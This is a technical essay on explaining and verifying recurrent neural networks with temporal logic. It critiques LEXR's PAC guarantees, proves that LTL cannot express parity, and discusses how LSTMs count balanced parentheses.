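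Ghosh and Neider put nineteen queries to the network. Several were sanity checks with the expected answer ⊥, because no valid address satisfies the query. LEXR returned ⊥ for words that begin with @, for words that begin with a dot and for words made only of digits. For the query m, "the word begins with a digit", ⊥ would also have been right. But LEXR returned

X(X(X(X(X ∘))))

Each X moves one position to the right of the first symbol, so five of them put the dot at the sixth symbol. (The paper's text speaks of the fifth position, but the formula in its table has five X's.)

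This answer shows, without any statistics, that the network accepts some word that begins with a digit. The learner searches for a smallest formula, so it would not have returned one of size six if ⊥, which has size one, had fitted the sample. The sample must therefore have contained a word with the label 1, meaning that the word begins with a digit and the network accepts it. The same reasoning applies to any query whose expected answer is ⊥. If LEXR returns a formula of size two or more, the network violates the requirement on at least one word. Ghosh and Neider found other violations this way, including accepted words with two @'s and accepted words with no dot after the @. They consider this promising for verification, which is a fair claim when it comes to finding errors.

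This formula is almost certainly the last conjecture the learner had made when time ran out, so it does not show that the network looks for a dot at the sixth symbol. An answer must be false of every word outside the query, but this formula is true of ppppp∘, which is outside the query because it begins with a letter. If the verifier draws words of at least six symbols uniformly, 18.75% of them begin with something other than a digit and have a dot in sixth place. A formula with that error rate would pass a test of 74 words about twice in ten million attempts.

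Even if we read the formula only as a claim about words that begin with a digit, LEXR's other answers conflict with it. For the query ¬p, "the word does not begin with a letter", LEXR returned m ∧ X X X ⊤, which means that the word begins with a digit and has at least four symbols. Since LEXR had found that the network rejects words beginning with @ or a dot, the queries m and ¬p cover practically the same accepted words. Yet the answer for m requires a dot as the sixth symbol, while the answer for ¬p allows any symbols after the digit. The answer for ¬p also implies that the network accepts mmmm, but LEXR's answer for words made only of digits is ⊥.

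These formulas probably reflect chance features of the sample. The verifier drew a few wrongly accepted words, and the learner searched for the smallest formula that separated them from the rejected ones. A dot at the same position in each wrongly accepted word would be enough for this. Those words would help an engineer more than the formula. LEXR has them in its sample, but the paper prints only the formulas for this network.

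Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognize simple email addresses over a 38-character alphabet, and it reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training words and 2,000 test words. Their extraction method looks for disagreements between a proposed automaton and a simplified picture of the network's state space. Within seconds it found that the network accepted 25.net, 5x.nem and 2hs.net, none of which contains an @. (Their version of the task allowed a leading digit.) These words make the error easy to see, but "the network ignores the @" would be too simple a rule, because the network correctly rejected 9s.not, which also lacks an @.

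A short, correct description of that network may not exist. After 178 seconds the method proposed an automaton with 134 states, and its accuracy on the training words was close to random guessing. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton. If Ghosh and Neider's email network is similar, no amount of extra time would have replaced the nested X operators with a readable rule.

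### Which words did the verifier draw?

In the email experiment, the verifier probably drew its words from a different distribution than the test set. Every counterexample to ⊥ for the query m is a word that the network misclassifies, and the network misclassified about one test word in 3,800. If the verifier had drawn from the same distribution, ⊥ would have passed the first test of 74 words about 98% of the time, and LEXR would normally have returned it. But Ghosh and Neider report that the verifier found several counterexamples.

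Neither the paper nor the README of *LEXR* names the distribution for which the guarantee holds. In this experiment, the difference between that distribution and the test set's happened to help, because it exposed errors that the test set had missed. But a reader who knows only ε and δ can't tell what kind of words the 95% refers to.

Weiss and colleagues compared their search with random sampling on the same email network. The random sampler tried up to 1,000 words of each length, shortest first. In 400 seconds, the only counterexample it found was one of the two words they had supplied at the start. A verifier that sampled this way would have certified an almost empty explanation of a network that accepts 25.net.

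### Rare queries

LEXR measures the error of a formula over all words, including those that do not satisfy the query. Consider the formula ⊥. It is wrong about a word exactly when the network accepts the word and the query ψ is true of it. If R is the network and D the verifier's distribution, then

error(⊥) = P_D(R accepts u and u satisfies ψ) ≤ P_D(u satisfies ψ)

If the query has a probability below ε, the error of ⊥ is also below ε, whatever the network does. This makes ⊥ an acceptable explanation every time, so the user learns nothing from receiving it.

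This affects results that Ghosh and Neider present as successes. They trained another network to recognise balanced parentheses, with l for a left parenthesis, r for a right one and a for any other symbol. The query G l selects the words that consist only of left parentheses. LEXR returned ⊥, and because no such word is balanced, they count this as a sanity check that the network passed.

Suppose the verifier draws ten-symbol words and the three symbols are equally likely. Only one of the 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible words satisfies G l, the one made up entirely of left parentheses, so each draw has about a 0.0017% chance of producing it. The first batch of 74 words has about a 0.13% chance of containing it, so even if the network accepted every string of left parentheses, ⊥ would pass the first test 99.87% of the time. The verifier would probably miss the error in all 250 of Ghosh and Neider's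 runs. It would have to draw about 177,000 words to have a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once.

The result changes if the verifier first chooses a length from 1 to 10, each equally likely, and then the symbols. The query then has a probability of almost exactly 5%, and a batch of 74 words contains three or four words made only of l's. But two thirds of these are the single symbol l, and most of the others are ll, so the test would provide evidence about very short words but hardly any about llllllll.

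For more common queries, the guarantee is weaker but does not disappear. If the total error is below ε, the error among words that satisfy the query is below ε/P_D(ψ). A quarter of uniform words over the email alphabet begin with a digit, so with ε = 0.05 an explanation for the query m may be wrong about up to 20% of them. An answer of ⊥ to that query would not mean the network rejects all addresses with a leading digit.

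The query ⊤ has probability 1, but a similar problem can arise if the network accepts very few words. Only about 1.1% of uniformly random twenty-symbol words satisfy G(a → X b), so for a network that had learned this rule perfectly, ⊥ would be an acceptable explanation with ε = 0.05.

### Measuring error inside the query

The weakness with rare queries has a simple repair. We can require that the formula be wrong on less than a share ε of the words that satisfy the query:

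P_D(φ is wrong about u | u satisfies ψ) < ε

The verifier draws words from D as before, discards those that do not satisfy ψ, and continues until it has a full batch. The words it keeps are independent draws from D conditioned on ψ, so the derivation of the batch sizes still holds.

The verifier discards some of the words it draws, so to keep r words it has to draw r/P_D(ψ) on average. The table shows this average for the 74 words of the first round, assuming that all words have ten symbols and every symbol of the alphabet is equally likely.

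| Query | Meaning | Share of words | Error inside the query that the original guarantee allows | Draws for 74 usable words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | begins with a right parenthesis | 33.3% | 15% | 222 |
| m | begins with a digit | 25% | 20% | 296 |
| ¬F @ | contains no @ | 5.6% | 89% | about 1,300 |
| G l | only left parentheses | 0.0017% | 100% | about 4.4 million |

For the first three queries the extra computation is trivial, because the verifier only checks the query on the discarded words, and runs the network just on the 74 that remain. Keeping the method unchanged and choosing a smaller ε would be worse. For G l it would also take about 4.4 million words, and the network would have to classify each of them.

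The verifier can also construct suitable words directly, which avoids discarding most samples when very few words satisfy the query. It translates the query into a DFA, as Ghosh and Neider's prototype already does with its formulas. For each state and each number of remaining symbols, it counts the continuations that end in an accepting state, then chooses each next symbol in proportion to these counts. This samples uniformly from the words of a given length that satisfy the query. The DFA may be too large for some queries, but for G l it is tiny. The counts would also show that only one word of ten symbols satisfies G l, so a single run of the network is enough to check that length.

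After the repair, a formula φ no longer has to exclude the words outside the query ψ. It means "among the words that satisfy ψ, the network accepts those that satisfy φ". The formulas may therefore be smaller. For the network that looks for an a and the query F b, F a would be enough, where LEXR had to return F a ∧ F b. A user who wants a formula that is also correct outside the query can take φ ∧ ψ.

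The repaired definition can still miss errors that are rare within the query. It allows ⊥ for the query m if the network accepts fewer than 5% of the words that begin with a digit. Accepted words probably resemble valid addresses, and uniform sampling rarely produces such words. Sampling nearly valid words would make sense. Weiss and colleagues did this for their training and test sets, making invalid addresses by adding, removing, changing or moving up to nine characters of valid ones. Their network still accepted 25.net, despite scoring 100% on the test set. A better distribution makes such errors easier to find, but a sample that contains none can't rule them out.

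### Proving a formula

We can rule out errors on short words by testing every one. There are 349,525 words of at most ten symbols over the email alphabet that begin with a digit, and a network with ten hidden units can easily process them all. If it rejected every one, that would prove that it accepts no word of at most ten symbols that begins with a digit, and the proof would not depend on a distribution over words. Exhaustive testing soon becomes infeasible as words get longer. The verifier found its counterexample to G(a → X b) at 34 symbols, and there are about 17 quadrillion words of that length over {a, b, c}.

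In *Property Checking with Interpretable Error Characterization for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mayr, Yovine and Visca use sampling, as in their earlier on-the-fly method, to learn an automaton for the words that violate a given requirement. If the requirement fails, the automaton describes the errors as a group rather than giving just one counterexample. An empty automaton means only that violations are probably rare under the chosen distribution.

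A proof has to cover every possible sequence. In *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025) try to give such proofs for agents controlled by a recurrent network. An agent observes its environment, updates its hidden state and acts, and the environment may respond in more than one way. The user supplies an LTL formula whose basic statements are linear inequalities about the environment, such as "the pole leans by at most this angle". The system satisfies the formula if it is true of every possible run, however improbable.

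A small network from their paper shows what this involves. It has two inputs x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1 and a single memory value z, which starts at 0. With ReLU(v) = max(0, v), each step computes

y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), new z = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + z)

A quick way to check whether z can ever exceed 2 is to track only the lowest and highest possible value of each quantity. Since y₁ is at most 1 and y₂ is at least 0, z can grow by at most 1 per step. This proves z ≤ 2 after two steps, but after three steps the bound is 3, which doesn't settle the question. The method doesn't account for y₁ and y₂ depending on the same inputs. If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y₁ − y₂ = −2x₁, and otherwise it is −(x₁ + x₂). Neither is ever positive, so z stays at 0 for all inputs and all times, which proves G(z ≤ 2).

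For larger networks, Hosseini and colleagues handle these cases with a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are systems of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU adds a variable that indicates which case applies. They run the quick method first, and where it can show that only one case is possible, the solver has fewer cases to check.

In principle, this procedure can decide any formula that concerns only a fixed number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide every formula that lacks such a limit, but some of these formulas can still be settled. To prove a G formula, it is enough to find a set of states that contains all starting states, that the system cannot leave, and in which the required condition is always true. In the small network, the set of states with z = 0 has these properties. To refute an F formula,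 it is enough to find a run that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, because the system can then repeat that loop forever.

The experiments used networks with one or two recurrent layers of 8 to 32 units each. In one task the agent balances a pole on a cart, and the formula requires the pole to stay within a given angle forever and the cart to stay near the centre. For a policy with two layers of 16 units, the method proved the formula for all four angles tested, in 5 to 12 seconds each. For a policy with a single layer of 16 units, it refuted all four in under 3 seconds each. With a single layer of 32 units, two of the four attempts hit the limit of 10,000 seconds. In a task with two or four agents, the running time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps, and the experiments stopped at nine steps.

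These proofs also apply only to an approximated system, because Hosseini and colleagues replaced the trigonometric functions in the pole's physics with piecewise-linear approximations. A solver of this kind would need similar approximations for the smooth functions in the LSTMs that LEXR explained. Those LSTMs are comparable in size to the networks Hosseini and colleagues tested, but a 34-symbol word is much longer than the 9 to 20 steps their experiments covered.

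LEXR could generate a formula, and a solver could then try to prove it for words up to a certain length. Neither can replace the other, because the solver needs a formula to start from. An engineer could have used the solver to check G(a → X b) and might have found a counterexample, but would have had no reason to check G(a → X(c U b)) before LEXR generated it.

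## A network that checks for an even number: what the logic cannot say

LTL can express the rules F a and G(a → X b) and the pattern for email addresses, but not the rule "the word contains an even number of a's". A recurrent network can compute this rule with a single number, the state s, which starts at 0. Each a replaces s with 1 − s, every other symbol leaves s unchanged, and the classifier accepts if the final s is below 0.5. On abba, the state is 1, 1, 1 and then 0, so the network accepts.

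A DFA for this language has two states and can be described in half a line of English. A short proof shows that no LTL formula, however long, can express the same language.

### Four descriptions of the same languages

LTL has the same expressive power as several formalisms that look quite different. One is first-order logic over words, in which variables stand for positions, x < y means that x comes before y, and a(x) means that the symbol at position x is an a. In this notation G(a → X b) becomes

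∀x (a(x) → ∃y (b(y) ∧ x < y ∧ ¬∃z (x < z ∧ z < y)))

The last part makes sure that no position lies between x and y.

Another is the star-free expression, which builds a language from single symbols and the empty set with union, concatenation and complement. It has no star, the operator that repeats a part any number of times. Complement still gives infinite languages, since the complement of the empty set is the set of all words, which we can abbreviate as W. The words over {a, b, c} in which a b directly follows every a are the complement of

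W a ∪ W a a W ∪ W a c W

that is, all words except those that end in a or contain aa or ac.

For a set L of non-empty finite words, the following statements are equivalent:

- Some LTL formula defines L.
- Some first-order formula over words defines L.
- Some star-free expression defines L.
- L is regular, and its smallest DFA is counter-free (a term explained below).

Hans Kamp proved in his 1968 thesis that first-order logic has the same expressive power as a temporal logic with "until" and its past counterpart, "since". In 1980, Gabbay, Pnueli, Shelah and Stavi showed that the past operators are unnecessary if evaluation starts at the first position. Schützenberger had already characterised the star-free languages in 1965 by an algebraic property that a program can check, and McNaughton and Papert's *Counter-Free Automata* (1971) connected them with first-order logic and counter-free automata.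 De Giacomo and Vardi state the correspondence between LTL and the star-free languages for finite words. *On the Expressiveness of State Space Models via Temporal Logics* (Alsmann, Noori and Lange, 2026) uses a version of LTL that has only past operators and starts at the last position. It also defines exactly the star-free languages, so the direction of reading makes no difference.

The first-order version lacks quantifiers over sets of positions. Its variables stand for single positions, and each formula has a fixed number of them. If we could also quantify over sets, we could define "an even number of a's" by requiring a set that contains the first a, then every second a, and not the last one. Logic with such quantifiers defines all regular languages.

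### Automata with and without counters

A DFA has a counter if, for some state q and word w, reading w once leads from q to a different state, but reading w several times in a row leads back to q. A DFA without a counter is called counter-free.

The DFA for an even number of a's has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even", which is accepting. Reading an a switches the state, and reading a b leaves it unchanged. Reading w = a twice takes the DFA from "even" to "odd" and back to "even", so it has a counter.

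A DFA can have two states without containing a counter. The DFA for F a also has two states, "no a yet" and "a seen", but no word leads from the second back to the first. The DFA for "the last symbol is an a" can move back and forth between its two states, but its state depends only on the last symbol, so reading a word w twice leads to the same state as reading it once.

Ronca, Knorozova and De Giacomo (2022), in *Automata Cascades*, describe such automata as flip-flops. A flip-flop stores one bit, and each input sets the bit to 1, resets it to 0 or leaves it alone. No input swaps 0 and 1. By connecting flip-flops in a chain, where each one reads the input and the outputs of those before it, we can build all counter-free automata and only those. For the remaining regular languages we need other components, such as a counter modulo n, which returns to 0 after n steps. Ronca and colleagues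 give the everyday example of "something happens every 24 hours" for such a counter.

LTL can count up to a fixed number, so the word "counter" can mislead here. The only counting LTL cannot express is the kind that starts over, as in a check for an even number. The formula F(a ∧ X F(a ∧ X F a)) means that there are at least three a's. Its DFA moves through the states for zero, one and two a's to a final state for three or more, where it stays. The DFA for the toy network with the factor 0.9 also stops counting, after seven symbols without an a.

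The test must use the smallest DFA for the language. A larger one can contain a counter that doesn't affect which words it accepts. For example, a DFA that accepts every word can have two accepting states and switch between them each time it reads the letter a. A network can likewise track parity internally without using it in its decisions.

### Why no formula works

The proof needs only words made of a's. Let the X-nesting of a formula be the largest number of X's that stand inside one another. X X a ∨ X b has X-nesting 2, and a formula with no X has X-nesting 0. We want to show the following:

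A formula with X-nesting k has the same truth value on all words aⁿ with n > k.

The value of an LTL formula depends only on the current position and later ones, so its value at position 2 of aⁿ is the same as its value on aⁿ⁻¹. We can now prove the statement by induction, going from smaller formulas to those built from them.

The formula a is true on every aⁿ, and any other symbol is false on every aⁿ. If the statement holds for φ and ψ, it also holds for ¬φ and φ ∨ ψ, because their values on a word depend only on the values of φ and ψ on that word.

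Suppose X φ has X-nesting k. Then φ has X-nesting k − 1. For n > k, the word aⁿ has at least two symbols, so X φ has the same value on aⁿ as φ has on aⁿ⁻¹. Since n − 1 > k − 1, this value is the same for all such n.

U takes a little more work because it can refer to positions arbitrarily far away. But we can unfold its definition by one step. For n ≥ 2, φ U ψ is true on aⁿ exactly if

ψ is true on aⁿ, or φ is true on aⁿ and φ U ψ is true on aⁿ⁻¹.

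Let k be the X-nesting of φ U ψ, and suppose n − 1 > k. By induction, φ and ψ each have the same value on aⁿ as on aⁿ⁻¹.

- If ψ is true on both words, φ U ψ is true on both.
- If ψ and φ are false on both words, φ U ψ is false on both, because neither way of making it true is available at the first position.
- If ψ is false and φ is true on both words, the unfolded definition reduces to "φ U ψ is true on aⁿ⁻¹", so the values on aⁿ and aⁿ⁻¹ agree.

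The values for neighbouring lengths therefore agree once both lengths exceed k, which completes the induction. F and G need no separate treatment because they abbreviate formulas with U.

Suppose a formula with X-nesting k were true on exactly those words aⁿ with n even. It would have the same value on aᵏ⁺¹ and aᵏ⁺², but one of these words has even length and the other has odd length. So no such formula exists. A formula for "an even number of a's" over a larger alphabet would also have to be correct on words made only of a's, so that language has no formula either.

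The table shows what happens to three attempts, where X³ stands for three X's in a row.

| Formula | X-nesting | a | aa | aaa | aaaa | aaaaa | aaaaaa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X⊤ | 1 | false | true | true | true | true | true |
| X⊤ ∧ ¬X²⊤ | 2 | false | true | false | false | false | false |
| (X⊤ ∧ ¬X²⊤) ∨ (X³⊤ ∧ ¬X⁴⊤) | 4 | false | true | false | true | false | false |

The third formula is correct on words up to length five and stays false on all longer words. We could extend it to length 50 or 500, but the same proof shows that the formula would have to grow. A formula that is correct on all words of a's up to length N has different values on aᴺ⁻¹ and aᴺ, so its X-nesting is at least N − 1 and its size at least N.

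The induction also works if a fixed word x comes before the a's and a fixed word y comes after them. A formula with X-nesting k can't distinguish x aⁿ y from x aⁿ⁺¹ y when n > k. This stronger version helps determine whether the logic can express other languages.

### Neighbours on both sides of the line

Whether a rule mentions even numbers says little about whether it has a formula. The language (ab)*, which contains ab, abab, ababab and so on, has only words of even length. Over the alphabet {a, b}, this formula defines it:

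a ∧ G(a → X b) ∧ G(b → ¬X b)

The word must begin with *a*, every *a* must be immediately followed by *b*, and no *b* may be immediately followed by another *b*. Any word that meets these conditions has even length. Because the letters alternate, the formula only needs to compare neighbouring letters.

A task called Even Pairs goes further in this direction. The network has to decide whether a word over {a, b} contains an even number of places where the symbol changes, from a to b or from b to a. That sounds just like parity. But an even number of changes means that the last symbol equals the first, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy*, point out when they explain why the task is easy. LTL can define it:

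(a ∧ F(a ∧ ¬X⊤)) ∨ (b ∧ F(b ∧ ¬X⊤))

By contrast, Wolper showed in 1983 that LTL has no formula for "there is an a at every even position, and anything may stand elsewhere". His result concerned infinite sequences, and our stronger version covers finite words. The word aⁿb belongs to this language exactly when n is even, because the b then stands at an odd position. No LTL formula can keep alternating between true and false on these words as n grows. The formula X a ∧ G(a → ¬X X ¬a), for example, wrongly rejects aaba. It requires an a at position 2 and also requires that the symbol two places after any a, if there is one, is an a. The a at position 1 therefore forces an a at position 3, where the language allows any symbol.

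Linear temporal logic can express some of the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark for learning grammars and for extracting automata from networks, but not others. The table uses the definitions listed in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging* (Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022). For each language, it gives either a formula or a family of words on which the correct verdict keeps changing, however long the words get.

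| No. | Accepted words over {a, b} | In LTL? | Formula, or words that rule one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | only a's | yes | G a |
| 2 | (ab)* | yes | a ∧ G(a → X b) ∧ G(b → ¬X b) |
| 3 | an even number of b's follows every odd run of a's | no | aⁿb: accepted only for even n |
| 4 | no aaa | yes | G ¬(a ∧ X a ∧ X X a) |
| 5 | even number of a's and even number of b's | no | aⁿ: accepted only for even n |
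| 6 | the numbers of a's and b's leave the same remainder when divided by 3 | no | aⁿ: accepted only for n divisible by 3 |
| 7 | b's, then a's, then b's, then a's, each possibly none | yes | ¬F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F(a ∧ F b))) |

The formula for language 7 excludes words that contain an a, then a b, then another a, then another b, possibly with other letters in between. All other words fit the pattern.

### Do trained networks learn such rules?

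A hand-built parity network tells us little about practice, since training may never find the right weights. Most evidence from trained networks suggests that it can. Merrill and Tsilivis trained simple recurrent networks with 100 hidden units on 100,000 words of length 100 for each Tomita language. Within a few epochs, all seven networks reached 100% accuracy on longer, held-out words, including those for languages 3, 5 and 6. Merrill and Tsilivis then extracted automata that matched the networks.

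In an earlier study, *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang and Niepert (2019) trained GRUs, a type of recurrent network with gates, for up to an hour per language. The networks reached 100% training accuracy on languages 1 to 4 and 7, but not on 5 and 6, the two that depend on how many a's and b's occur in the whole word. Because training was limited to an hour, this doesn't show that GRUs can't learn them. Merrill and Tsilivis may also have got better results partly because they labelled every prefix of every word, which trained their networks on how the correct answer changes after each symbol.

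Delétang and colleagues tested longer words more systematically. They trained networks on lengths from 1 to 40 and tested them on lengths from 41 to 500. Both simple recurrent networks and LSTMs scored 100% on parity, as well as on a task that requires following moves around a cycle of five positions. These are the best scores from ten random starting points and several settings, so they show what training can achieve and not what it usually does. (Not every architecture manages this; transformers scored 52% on parity, where guessing gives 50%.)

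They also examined the internal states of a network trained on parity. These formed four clusters, although two would have been enough. According to the figure, the clusters record the parity so far and the last symbol, but according to a passage elsewhere in the text, the network tracked the parity of both the zeros and the ones. Either way, the states resembled those of a finite automaton with a counter.

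A network could pass all these tests and still not compute parity. Suppose the state t starts at 0.5, each a replaces t with −0.99t + 0.001, a b leaves it unchanged, and the classifier accepts if t is positive. The sign of t should flip with every a, and it does for the first 686. But t also gets closer to a point just above zero. At the 687th a it stays positive, and from then on the network accepts everything. A test on lengths up to 500 would show 100% accuracy.

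This network's language has an LTL formula, since it consists of words with an even number of a's or at least 687 a's. The formula would need a size of at least 686, because it has to distinguish 685 a's from 686. Whether a trained network is strictly outside LTL therefore matters little in practice. Delétang and colleagues saw accuracy decline slightly with length on some tasks, which they attribute to accumulating small numerical errors, and they do not claim that their networks work at every length.

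*RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2025) does not include parity, so its results do not answer the same question for newer training methods. The study trained recurrent networks to recognise 27 languages of infinite words. The networks read each word as a finite beginning u and a part v that repeats forever, with a separator between them. All 27 languages came from LTL formulas, so none required a counter, and writing the words as u and v does not introduce one.

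The study is still a useful warning that networks can fail on long sequences. The training sequences had at most 64 symbols and the test sequences at most 512. On 25 of the 27 targets, accuracy on the longer sequences was above 98%. On the other two, it was perfect for shorter sequences but fell to 50% from lengths of about 345 and 300 onward. A test that stopped at 250 symbols would have missed both failures. Pert and colleagues suspect that these networks failed to remember an event that permanently determines the output. Remembering such an event is a flip-flop's task, so networks can fail on long inputs even when LTL can express the rule.

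### What LEXR would do with a parity network

None of Ghosh and Neider's six networks learned parity, so we have to work out the result from the algorithm. If LTL is too weak to explain the network inside the query, whether the loop repeats forever depends on the distribution D. Ghosh and Neider write that it does repeat forever in this case, which is not quite right.

If D produces no words longer than N, it can produce only finitely many words. LTL can define any finite set of words, so some formula is correct on every word the verifier can draw. Given unlimited time, LEXR would stop. Even if D produces words of every length, the words longer than some N have a total probability below ε, so a formula that is correct up to length N satisfies the accuracy requirement. A PAC explanation therefore exists for every network, and for a parity network it is a formula fitted to the tested lengths.

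We can write one down. Let E₀ be G ¬a, and let

Eₘ = G ¬a ∨ (¬a U (a ∧ X(¬a U (a ∧ ¬X¬Eₘ₋₁))))

Eₘ is true if the word has no a, or if it has at least two a's and the part after the second a is either empty or satisfies Eₘ₋₁. ¬X¬ is the weak "next", which is true at the end of the word. Eₘ accepts the words in which the number of a's is even and at most 2m. Among words of at most 20 symbols, E₁₀ therefore accepts exactly those with an even number of a's. Its size is 93, since E₀ has three subformulas and each of the ten steps adds nine.

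The table compares E₁₀ with a perfect parity network on uniformly random words over {a, b}.

| Word length | Fidelity of E₁₀ |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 99.4% |
| 40 | 81.3% |
| 50 | 56.3% |
| 60 | 50.5% |

LEXR would probably not reach E₁₀. A smaller formula may also be correct up to length 20, but its size must be at least 20. The formulas that LEXR returned in the earlier sections had at most seven subformulas. The learner's propositional problem grows with the cube of the formula's size, so going from size 7 to 20 makes it about 23 times larger, without counting any added difficulty in solving it. The verifier would reject the small formulas almost at once, because a formula that is wrong on half of all words passes a test of 74 words with a probability of about one in 10²². LEXR would therefore keep adding counterexamples until it ran out of time, and the user would see that it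 had failed.

With some sampling distributions, the verifier is likely to miss this failure. If it draws ten-symbol words in which each symbol is an a with probability 1/100, G ¬a is wrong on only 0.4% of them and passes the first test about 73% of the time, although it is wrong on about half the words with many a's.

### Why fidelity falls to 50%

Every fixed formula, including E₁₀, approaches 50% fidelity to a parity network on uniformly random words as the words get longer. The reason is in the stronger version of the proof.

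Let k be the formula's X-nesting, and consider two blocks of the same length:

u = aᵏ⁺¹ bᵏ⁺² and v = aᵏ⁺² bᵏ⁺¹

Replacing u with v only lengthens one long run and shortens another, so the formula's value stays the same. But the network's output flips, because v contains one more a than u.

Suppose we cut a random word into consecutive pieces of length 2k + 3 and find the first piece equal to u or v. Replacing that piece with the other block gives a different word of the same length, and a second exchange restores the original. This sorts all words that contain such a piece into pairs. The formula classifies both words in a pair the same way, while the network classifies them differently, so the formula agrees with the network on exactly one word in each pair and therefore on exactly half of these words.

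Only words without such a piece can move the fidelity away from 50%. If their share is p, the fidelity is between (1 − p)/2 and (1 + p)/2, and p shrinks towards zero as the words get longer. For a formula with X-nesting 1 over {a, b}, the blocks are aabbb and aaabb. For words of 200 symbols, p is at most 7.6%, so the fidelity is between about 46% and 54%. With a larger X-nesting, the fidelity can stay away from 50% at greater lengths, as it does for E₁₀.

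### Finding out from the network

A user can detect the problem without running LEXR for long by feeding the network a, aa, aaa and so on, and recording the verdicts. If the verdict still changes between aⁿ and aⁿ⁺¹, every exact formula has an X-nesting of at least n. Even a slow network can easily process 500 words, which could show that any exact formula has a size of at least 500. Repeating one symbol does not reveal every counter, since the repeated part may be longer or need a particular beginning or ending. If a DFA has been extracted from the network, a program can check it for all counters, because words can act on its finitely many states in only finitely many ways.

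Queries offer another way to get something out of LTL. If we ask only about words with fewer than three a's, the network accepts those with none or two. With the repaired definition from the previous section, where the formula only has to be correct inside the query, this answer is enough:

F a → F(a ∧ X F a)

The formula means that a word containing an a contains at least two. Its size is six, which is within LEXR's range. If we raise the limit to five a's, the answer becomes "none, two or four", and most people would guess that the number must be even. LTL can't state that general rule, but a few local explanations can suggest it. The verifier would have to construct words that satisfy the query directly, since only about 0.02% of random twenty-symbol words over {a, b} have fewer than three a's.

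### Logics that can define parity

We can also extend the logic with predicates for positions, as Alsmann and colleagues do. MOD(r, m) is true at position i if i leaves the remainder r when divided by m. Wolper's example becomes G(MOD(0, 2) → a), and F(MOD(0, 2) ∧ ¬X⊤) means that the word has even length. Both formulas are short and easy to read. Tomita language 3 also becomes definable, because the parity of a run's length follows from where the run starts and ends.

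These predicates do not help a formula check whether the number of a's in a word is even, because they count every symbol. Let M be a common multiple of the values of m in a formula's predicates, and consider words made of n copies of the block a bᴹ⁻¹. The block has length M, so every copy starts at a position with the same remainders. The predicates therefore have the same pattern in every copy and cannot distinguish the copies. For large n, the formula has the same value on n and n + 1 copies, as an ordinary LTL formula would, but the extra copy adds one a and changes the parity. Languages 5 and 6 also remain undefinable. The extended logic defines exactly the regular languages in AC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve.

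Linear dynamic logic, which De Giacomo and Vardi adapted to finite words in the same paper as LTL, covers all regular languages. It has formulas of the form ⟨ρ⟩φ, where ρ is a regular expression. Such a formula means that some stretch of the word from here matches ρ, and that φ is true where the stretch ends. For an even number of a's we can write

⟨((¬a)* a (¬a)* a)* (¬a)*⟩ end

where ¬a matches any one symbol other than a, and "end" is true after the last symbol. If we count the parts of the regular expression like subformulas, the formula has size nine, and it is correct at every length. The Property Specification Language (PSL), an industrial standard for describing hardware, also combines LTL with regular expressions and reaches the same languages. Ghosh and Neider planned to replace LEXR's learner with one for PSL.

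With such a learner, LEXR could in principle find the exact rule of a parity network. The search would be harder because the extra operators create many more candidates of each size. The result would also lose some of LTL's advantage over automata. The regular expression above is close to a procedure (skip to an a, skip to another, and repeat), and probably few readers would find it clearer than a diagram of the two-state automaton.

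The expression grows quickly for larger counters, while the automaton for counting modulo n needs only n states. Both can describe only regular languages, so neither can describe a network that keeps an unbounded count.

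## Balanced parentheses: counting and nesting

Balanced parentheses are the standard example of a language that needs an unbounded count. In the words for Ghosh and Neider's parentheses network, l again stands for "(", r for ")" and a for any other symbol. The word larlr, or "(a)()", is balanced, but llr, or "(()", is not, because one opening parenthesis is never closed.

We can check a word with a count that starts at 0, goes up by one at each l and goes down by one at each r. The word is balanced if the count never falls below 0 and ends at 0. The highest value of the count is the word's nesting depth, so llrr has depth 2.

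No DFA can recognize balanced parentheses for all words. Suppose one could, and feed it l, ll, lll and so on. It has finitely many states, so two of these words, lⁱ and lʲ with i ≠ j, lead to the same state. The DFA therefore accepts both lⁱrⁱ and lʲrⁱ or rejects both, but only the first is balanced. The language is therefore not regular. Every LTL formula defines a regular language, so no formula can define this one, and the regular expressions that worked for parity don't help either.

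### How an LSTM counts

An LSTM has a memory vector c, the cell state, in addition to its output h. For a single coordinate, the update is

c_t = f_t · c_{t−1} + i_t · c̃_t and h_t = o_t · tanh(c_t)

The gates f, i and o lie between 0 and 1, and the proposed change c̃ lies between −1 and 1. All four depend on the current symbol and the previous output. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) pointed out in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that these ranges make counting easy. With f = i = 1, the cell adds c̃ to its old value, so the network only has to produce c̃ = 1 at an l and c̃ = −1 at an r. Training can bring the gates to 1 and hold them there fairly easily because 1 is at the end of their range.

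The count alone would accept rl, which goes to −1 and back to 0. The network also has to notice an r that arrives when the count is 0. Merrill, Weiss and colleagues (2020), in *A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures*, gave a gate that does this. With our symbols it is

i_t = σ(10N·h_{t−1} − 2N·[the symbol is r] + N)

where the bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and N is very large. If an r arrives at count 0, the sum is −N and the gate closes. If the count is 1 or more, h is at least 0.76 and the gate stays open. The same expression with all signs reversed gives a gate that opens only at an r with count 0, and a second coordinate can use it to record the error. The classifier accepts if both coordinates are 0 at the end.

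Merrill and colleagues study "saturated" networks, in which N goes to infinity and every gate is exactly open or shut. After n symbols, the memory of a saturated LSTM takes about log n bits, enough to store a count up to n. Saturated simple recurrent networks and GRUs have a fixed amount of memory, like a DFA. In a GRU, the new state is a weighted average of the old state and a number between −1 and 1, so it stays in that range, and a count that changed the state in equal steps would soon reach the limit.

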